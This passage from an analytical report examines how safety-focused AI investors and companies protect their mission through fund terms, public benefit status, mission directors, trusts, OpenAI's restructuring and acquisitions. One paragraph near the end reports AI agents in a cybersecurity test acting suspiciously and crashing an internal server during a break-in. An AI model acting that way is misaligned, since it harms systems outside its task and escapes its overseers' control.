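Managers usually set their own targets, and the handbook favors a "minimal viable impact" over an ambitious one. A manager who needs only 80% of a modest target may have little reason to act differently. In EIF's *Impact Investing Market Pulse*, 18% of respondents said that linked carry changed how they invest, because they put impact first. Another 61% said it did not, because they believed impact and returns naturally go together. However, EIF's 2022 presentation put companies' progress at between 42% and 96% of target, depending on the sector, while many of the funds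 were still investing. The targets in the sectors with the least progress were therefore at least not trivial.

### What impact funds put in their contracts

Few funds use linked carry. Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues (2021), in *Contracts with (Social) benefits*, examined 207 legal documents from 53 impact funds, including agreements with investors and with the companies they backed. The researchers worked from a list compiled at the Wharton business school, whose staff had contacted 456 fund managers. Law students recorded the terms in each document. Of the 53 funds, 38 sought market returns and 13 accepted lower returns.

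| Term in the fund's documents | All funds | Market-return funds | Lower-return funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers impact when checking investments | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| Measures social impact | 72% | 71% | 69% |
| Generally prohibits negative impact | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| Uses an outside monitor or reporting system | 28% | 29% | 31% |
| Has an impact committee | 17% | 13% | 23% |
| Ties managers' pay to impact | 9% | 8% | 15% |

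The last column covers so few funds that 15% is two of them. Nearly all the funds gave limited partners an advisory role with real oversight of deals and conflicts, which the researchers believe is uncommon elsewhere.

Geczy and colleagues were surprised by how rare impact-linked pay is. An economic model predicts that people paid for the measurable part of a job will neglect the rest, at least when the two parts compete for their effort. A manager who earns carry only on profit should therefore neglect impact. One explanation is that profit and impact go together in some businesses. A clean energy company does more good as it sells more, so paying for profit does little harm. The researchers doubt that this applies to every fund, since many companies choose their social benefits separately from what they sell.

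Funds seem to rely on procedures instead. Among funds seeking market returns, those that made more specific promises to their LPs also tended to put more impact terms into their contracts with companies, which suggests the promises affected how managers negotiated. But the study didn't measure social results, the funds volunteered their documents, and the contracts date from 2016 or earlier. The Next Web (2026) reported that the venture firm Partech had linked its carry to impact in an industrial technology fund, which it said many funds had promised to do but few had put in a contract.

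No safety-motivated AI fund is publicly known to link its carry to safety results or to have an impact committee that can veto a deal, though some may have such terms in confidential agreements. Mythos Ventures' promise to analyze risks before investing resembles the most common term in the study, but LPs could enforce it more easily if it were in their agreement as well as in a launch post.

### Declining the more profitable deal

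A manager who wants to put safety first may have to give up some of the LPs' returns. Suppose a fund has $2M left and two companies to choose from. One sells tests that detect deception in AI models and is expected to return three times the investment. The other sells software that helps labs train models faster and is expected to return five times. Choosing the first gives up an expected $4M. If the fund is already in profit and the manager receives 20% of further gains, $3.2M of that would have gone to the LPs and $0.8M to the manager.

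A fund manager may invest in a company with a lower expected return for the sake of safety if the limited partners agreed to this. The manager still has to investigate the company properly and can't favor it because a friend founded it.

Some limited partners may have agreed only to a field of investment, such as AI assurance, and still expect a market return. The manager can reject a company that makes training software because it falls outside that field. But this agreement does not let the manager pick the less profitable of two assurance companies on safety grounds.

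If the LPs agreed only to seek the best return, the manager needs a financial reason to turn down the training software deal. There may be one, such as the risk of lawsuits, new regulation or a shortage of buyers. A manager who objects only because they believe the product is harmful should disclose this and ask the LPs to change the agreement or excuse the fund from the deal. A launch post about making AI safe is weak evidence that the LPs have already agreed to turn down deals for that reason.

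In a mixed fund, some LPs want safety to come first and others have not agreed to that. A side letter, which is a separate agreement with one LP, can't authorize the manager to sacrifice the other LPs' returns for safety. The manager could create a separate vehicle for the LPs who consent. Another option is impact-linked carry, which firms can put in a side letter, according to the handbook. This puts the manager's pay at risk, but the other LPs could still lose money if it leads the manager to choose less profitable deals.

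LPs would rarely be able to prove that a manager had broken these rules, because a manager can nearly always find a commercial reason for turning a company down. *Optimal Design of Limited Partnership Agreements* (2021) points out that managers' actions are hard to observe and that LPs have few ways to discipline them outside the agreement. An LP who cares about safety has the same problem, because the manager can take a profitable deal and argue that it helps safety. Both kinds of LP have more power when the manager asks them to invest in the next fund.

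Some LPs can also agree to a lower return more easily than others. In the survey by Geczy and colleagues, pension funds had invested in 30% of the market-return funds but only 17% of the others. Rich individuals and foundations were the most common LPs in both groups, and they are less likely to be legally accountable to someone else for the return. This makes them a natural source of money for a fund that wants the freedom to accept lower returns, and most of Juniper's known backers are rich individuals.

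### Granting and investing in the same field

The notes to McCormick's podcast interview cite Goodfire, one of his investments, as an example of career grants leading people into interpretability research. Such grants can also give Halcyon's fund an advantage that the donors didn't intend to pay for. If a $100,000 grant helps a researcher start a company, and the fund's stake in it gains $5M in value, the holder of a 20% carry could eventually earn $1M. The nonprofit might also hesitate to fund the company's competitors, or researchers who doubt that its product works.

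Macroscopic's gains stay within the nonprofit, so its conflict of interest is different. In 2021, the year it joined Anthropic's first funding round, it also committed $15M to the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to EA Forum. Its past grantees include the Institute for Law and AI, whose work covers rules that could affect Anthropic's value. There is no public sign that the shares influenced any grant. But Macroscopic can give more if Anthropic does well, and its grantees know that some of its money comes from Anthropic shares.

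US law prohibits a charity from passing its earnings to insiders, and private foundations can't make most kinds of deals with their own managers or large donors. These rules address private enrichment, so they wouldn't stop a grantmaker from declining to fund critics of a company it partly owns.

Under its InvestEU terms, the European Investment Fund (EIF) normally requires fund managers to be independent, but it allows exceptions in specialized fields where most of the experts work for a few companies connected to the fund's investors. The fund must then agree with the EIF on measures to limit conflicts of interest. AI safety is a small enough field to need such exceptions. An organization that both makes grants and invests could publish its holdings alongside its grants, exclude people with a financial stake from discussions of related grants, and ask outsiders to approve grants that would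 help a company it partly owns.

### Misleading claims about impact

In the United States, a rule under the Investment Advisers Act prohibits fund managers, including those who don't have to register with the SEC, from misleading current or prospective investors about important facts. In 2024 the SEC fined the asset manager WisdomTree $4M because funds it marketed as avoiding fossil fuels and tobacco had invested in both. A venture manager who told LPs that the fund excluded autonomous weapons and then bought shares in a company making them would be taking a similar risk.

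The European Union has more specific rules. Its Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation requires funds that promote environmental or social characteristics (Article 8 funds) to explain how they meet them. Funds with sustainable investment as their objective (Article 9 funds) must meet a stricter standard, which includes showing that their investments do no significant harm to other environmental or social goals. The regulation's examples of social objectives include reducing inequality but not preventing AI accidents, so a safety fund would have to argue that its work qualifies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this system with new product categories. Under EU guidelines, a fund with a word such as "impact" in its name should also put at least 80% of its money into investments that match its stated aims. The guidelines don't list "safe" among these words, so a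 name like Safe AI Fund would probably not trigger that requirement. The rules can also apply to American managers who market a fund to European investors.

Neither system makes it easy to challenge a vague claim. An investor can check "we never invest in frontier labs" against the portfolio, but "we invest to make AI beneficial" is almost impossible to disprove. A manager who makes the specific promise gives LPs something they can enforce, but also takes on a legal risk that a manager who makes the vague one largely avoids.

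## How a company's safety purpose survives later investors and a sale

A fund's promises to its limited partners bind the fund's manager, but not the companies the fund backs. By the time a start-up is valuable, it may have a dozen investors, most of whom bought shares only for the return. To keep the company to its purpose, a safety-motivated fund has to rely on the votes it still holds or on a *mission lock*, any legal device meant to keep a company to its purpose when owners or managers change.

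### Why an early investor's influence fades

Suppose a safety-motivated fund owns 10% of a company after the seed round, and the company then sells 20% of itself in each of three more rounds. Each round cuts every existing owner's percentage by a fifth, so the fund ends up with 10% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5.1%.

| | After seed | After Series A | After Series B | After Series C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
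| Founders and staff | 80% | 64% | 51.2% | 41% |
| Safety-motivated fund | 10% | 8% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Other seed investors | 10% | 8% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Later investors | none | 20% | 36% | 48.8% |
| Fund's share of all preferred shares | 50% | 22% | 13% | 9% |

The fund's influence falls faster than its ownership. Venture contracts usually require a majority of the preferred shares, the kind investors hold, to approve a sale or a change to the company's charter. The fund starts with half of that vote and ends with less than a tenth. By then the Series B and C investors can approve a sale without the other preferred shareholders' votes. The lead investor in each round usually takes a board seat too, and seed investors often give up theirs to keep the board small.

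Pro rata rights would let the fund keep its 10%, but doing so would cost $20M if the three rounds raised $10M, $40M and $150M. An investor with a SAFE has even less power at the start, because it has no vote until the SAFE converts.

Founders may still listen to an investor who helped them hire their first staff, but a fund that wants binding commitments has to get them in writing early, while the company still needs its money.

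### What public benefit status does

Delaware, where most venture-backed companies incorporate, introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The directors of a PBC must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A director who turns down a profitable contract on safety grounds therefore has a good legal defense. But unlike a nonprofit, a PBC can pay out its profits to shareholders, as the law professor Jens Dammann explains in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*.

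The law only requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh profit against public benefit, so they can still favor profit. Founders sometimes overstate this protection. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in an interview that if the two ever came into conflict, the law ensured that public benefit would win.

Enforcement is weak as well. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people harmed by the product can't. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. SAIF's usual 1% would not qualify on its own, and a fund would have to start with about 3.9% to own 2% after the three rounds in the example. In a listed company, shares worth $2M are enough if that is less than 2%. A small fund could therefore sue Anthropic's directors more easily than those of a start-up it had backed from the beginning, because it would need only $2M of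 Anthropic shares, or about 24,100 at the offer price.

Such a case would be hard to win. The law protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. A board that discussed the safety objections properly before choosing the more profitable product would probably win.

Shareholders can also end a company's benefit corporation status by a simple majority, unless the charter requires a larger one. Nevada has a similar kind of company, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became one in April 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it, and still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

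Accounts differ on whether public benefit corporation (PBC) status makes it harder to raise money. A founder of Fulcrum Research, a safety start-up, saw no sign that investors cared about its PBC status at the seed stage, and thought the same was true of another start-up, Theorem Labs. Decile Group, which trains new fund managers, warns in *Should a VC firm avoid investing in public benefit corporations?* that founders may find it harder to raise capital because they have to explain their choice. Two seed rounds are little evidence, but it makes sense for investors to be indifferent, because the status takes almost nothing away from them. For the same reason, it gives a safety-motivated fund little protection.

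A corporate form meant to protect a company's safety mission may do more to attract staff and reassure officials. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from a venture firm, argues that AI labs adopt such forms to show regulators and recruits that the mission comes first. It adds that a company can easily follow its mission when doing so also serves its financial interests. Its example is Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown, which would also keep rivals from catching up while Anthropic was ahead.

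### Mission seats and side letters

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation and added a stronger safeguard. It reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress.

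Apollo's board had three seats when it announced this, so Kokotajlo has one vote in three. If later investors take the fourth and fifth seats, he will have one in five, and a second mission director in the sixth seat would bring the mission directors back to a third of the votes. They can't stop a decision that all the other directors support, but they decide the vote if the others split evenly. They can also object before the company signs a contract, whereas shareholders may hear about it only afterward.

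Apollo Research hasn't said who will choose Kokotajlo's successor or whether shareholders could abolish the mission seats. Shareholders normally elect a Delaware company's directors, so the security of a mission seat depends on the charter or shareholder agreement that creates it. The company also has to fill the seat, and Luthien has put off filling its own.

Mission directors are independent of all funders, so neither Juniper nor SAIF can tell Kokotajlo how to vote. This gives them somewhat less influence, but he doesn't have to worry about their returns.

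An investor can instead ask the company for a side letter, a separate contract between the two. The company might promise to share its safety test results, let the investor observe board meetings, or give notice before it starts selling to a frontier lab.

Side letters have two weaknesses. The next lead investor can refuse to invest until the company ends them. And when a company breaks a contract, the usual remedy is compensation for financial loss. If the company drops its safety research and its shares double in value, the investor has lost nothing that a court can easily measure. A promise to share information is easier to enforce, because the investor can ask a court to order the company to produce the information. These letters are normally confidential, so nobody outside the deals knows how often safety-motivated funds get them.

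### Founder control and Anthropic's trust

Founders can protect a mission from investors by giving their own shares extra votes. Luthien considered giving founders seven votes per share and everyone else one, which would let founders keep a majority of the votes until they owned less than an eighth of the company. Preferred shareholders usually vote separately on a sale, so they can still block one.

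Extra votes for founders don't protect a company's mission from the founders. Musk controlled xAI when it gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. A safety-motivated fund that supports extra votes is relying on the founders not to change their minds or leave.

Anthropic tries to reduce that risk by combining founder control with an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects most of the directors, and the co-founders' joint share decides most other votes. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, the co-founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of the seven control it.

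The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but it can replace the directors who can.

When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Critics objected that nobody could judge this "failsafe" without knowing the thresholds, and that Amazon and Google might own enough shares to reach them.

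Anthropic's 2026 prospectus shows that Amazon and Google's main class of shares has no general voting rights, which largely removes the worry about those two investors. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees have a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. He also thinks the trustees look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

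The structure makes a hostile takeover very difficult and is meant to outlast the founders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a new majority of shareholders couldn't replace the whole board at once.

Anthropic's trust already existed when the company removed its commitment to pause development in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the change, so the removal doesn't prove that the trust failed. But the trust only gives certain people the power to judge what the mission requires, and they can decide that it no longer requires a particular promise. An investor who cares about a specific commitment needs it written into the charter or a contract.

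### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began with stronger protection for its purpose than most companies adopt. Its nonprofit controlled the for-profit subsidiary it set up in 2019, and the structure capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their control to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman had returned and most of those directors had left the board. Formal control was not enough for the directors, who could legally remove Altman but couldn't make his staff stay. ECGI's *Aligned structuring of AI startups* criticizes both OpenAI and Anthropic for concentrating on this kind of control.

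In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, saying this was necessary to raise more money. SoftBank later made part of a $40B investment conditional on a restructuring. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had to be satisfied that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, and they wouldn't accept the original plan. OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025.

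The table compares the three arrangements. It draws on the Future of Life Institute, the agreements with the two states, and a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of AI researchers, legal scholars and former OpenAI staff that opposed the original plan.

| | Capped-profit structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the business's directors | the nonprofit | the business's shareholders | the nonprofit |
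| Investors' profits | capped | uncapped | uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial share | everything above the caps | an ordinary shareholding | 26%, and more if OpenAI's value rises enough |
| Who has the final say on safety | the nonprofit's board | the business's board | a committee of the nonprofit's board |

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions. On safety and security questions, directors of OpenAI's new public benefit corporation (PBC) may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests, a much stricter rule than a PBC director's ordinary duty to balance the two. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the PBC's board but may attend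 its meetings.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the PBC to get the nonprofit's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or its main assets, or creates new shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit must also give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission.

These rights last only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. Everyone on that board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so the people who could give up the nonprofit's control were nearly the same people it was supposed to control. The 21 days' notice would at least give California time to go to court.

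### What the public lost

Critics still consider the outcome a loss. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, leaving the nonprofit in charge of it. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after artificial general intelligence is achieved. A lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan thought the result was much better, but called the end of the nonprofit's exclusive claim a "poignant loss".

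The nonprofit's financial loss depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Call the most that all capped investors together could have received C, and the total value available to owners V. Ignoring the nonprofit's small stake below the caps, it would have received V − C under the old structure. It now receives 0.26 × V, plus whatever the extra shares bring. The old structure pays more only if

V − C > 0.26 × V,

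which means V must exceed about 1.35 times C. If the caps had added up to $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have been better off under the old structure only if OpenAI's owners could share more than about $6.8 trillion. The new deal is better for the nonprofit in most ordinary futures, including ones in which OpenAI becomes one of the world's largest companies. It is worse in the extreme case that the caps were designed for. OpenAI never published the caps in full, so outsiders can't do the sum with real figures.

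The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes another critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Testimony from Kolter partly answers this criticism. According to a review of the first year by Not For Private Gain (2026), he testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

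The review raises more concern about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to the cybersecurity test on 27 June, but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this. Its members are part-time directors with no publicly known staff of their own, and their power to halt releases does little if an unreleased model causes harm and the committee doesn't know about it.

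OpenAI also had a year to appoint a second nonprofit director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board. It hadn't done so when the review appeared, about a month before the deadline, though it had added two people to both boards.

OpenAI weakened the legal protections for its mission under pressure to raise capital, and those that remained survived because two state officials had the legal power to object. An ordinary start-up has no equivalent safeguard, even if it is a public benefit corporation. Apollo faced a smaller version of OpenAI's constraint when it left its nonprofit host, because it had to hire an outside firm to value the intellectual property it was taking and then pay the nonprofit for it.

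### When a larger company buys the start-up

Most safety companies are more likely to be acquired than to face a struggle on OpenAI's scale, since acquisitions are a much more common exit than stock-market listings.

Once a buyer owns all the shares, it elects the directors and can rewrite the charter, so PBC status, mission seats and founders' extra votes end unless the buyer keeps them. These protections matter more before the sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell it for cash must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Directors of a PBC can probably accept a lower offer from a buyer who will continue the safety work, though courts have barely tested this.

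Larger firms have already bought several companies that test or protect AI systems.

| Company | Buyer | Announced | Where the technology was to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Cisco's AI Defense product |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | Check Point's security products |
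| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents |

Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point sell security to large companies, so they can offer these tools to far more customers than a start-up could. None of them is a frontier lab, and they have little reason to hide weaknesses in a lab's models. But the start-ups lost the freedom to choose their own research, and their new owners will probably pay for what customers request, which seldom includes tests for deception.

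Promptfoo lost a different kind of independence, because OpenAI was buying a tool that customers use to find weaknesses in applications that may run on models from OpenAI or its competitors. A customer might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would let the tool expose flaws in its own models. But Promptfoo's software was open source, and OpenAI said it would stay that way. Anyone can inspect the code, and if OpenAI neglected it, others could copy it and continue developing it.

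Goodfire stayed independent after OpenAI considered buying it, but its managers' reasons were commercial, and such reasons last only until someone offers enough.

### What an investor could have prevented

A safety-motivated fund that owned 5% of a company like Promptfoo could not have blocked the company's sale to a frontier lab by voting against it. Venture contracts often include a drag-along clause, which obliges small shareholders to sell once the board and a majority of shareholders have agreed.

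The fund could have asked at the seed stage for a veto over sales to frontier labs. Other shareholders would have good reasons to refuse. If a lab offers $300M and a security company offers $200M, vetoing the lab's offer would cost the fund $5M and the other shareholders $95M. Later investors would probably insist on removing the veto or pay less for their shares.

The fund would also have financial reasons not to use the veto. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire for $5B, an investor with 1% would have received $50M, and its limited partners would expect the fund manager to accept the sale unless they had agreed to put safety first. A ten-year fund eventually has to sell its shares, and a lab may be the only buyer.

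A better arrangement gives the veto to someone who gains nothing from the sale. The company could issue a single share with no right to profits and no vote except on a sale or a change of purpose, and give it to a nonprofit. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar veto, although it also owns a quarter of the company. Later funding rounds wouldn't weaken the veto, because it doesn't depend on what percentage of the company the nonprofit owns. Investors might accept a veto that covers only sales to companies training the most powerful models, since most possible buyers would remain.

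Publishing the safety work also protects it. If the company releases its test methods under an open license from the start, a buyer can stop improving them but can't take them back. However, competitors can use them too, and the methods might help people evade the tests. A safety-motivated fund can ask for an open license at the seed stage, and that may matter more than a board seat the fund will soon lose.

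### Does the need for profit defeat any structure?

Some critics argue that unusual corporate structures mostly distract lawmakers from the need for regulation. In their view, staying at the frontier takes so much computing that only profit-seeking companies can pay for it, and those companies won't fund a lab that might shelve a product for altruistic reasons. A lab must therefore maximize profit or fall behind. If its board resists, the suppliers can move their computing to a competitor and the staff can follow. They expect few boards to resist, because directors can always tell themselves that profit pays for safety.

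Anthropic had $131.8B in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, but it has also committed to about $895B of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8B due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96B, or about $68B a year at that rate, so the payments due within twelve months would take all of it. Founder control does not reduce those payments, and a long pause in selling new models would make them harder to meet.

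The argument is much weaker for a company that sells monitors or safety tests. Such a company might need only tens of millions of dollars, and it can buy ordinary cloud computing from several suppliers, so no single supplier can shut it down for resisting. Locks on control have also lasted outside AI. The Sulzberger family has elected most of the New York Times's directors for decades through a special class of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites this as one precedent for Anthropic's arrangement.

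Even a breakable lock can be useful if breaking it takes time and attracts attention. OpenAI needed more than ten months and the consent of two attorneys general to change its structure, and it had to drop its original plan. xAI, by contrast, gave up its benefit status more than a year before the public found out. A safety-motivated investor negotiating a lock should therefore ask who outside the company would learn of an attempt to remove it, and whether they could do anything about it.
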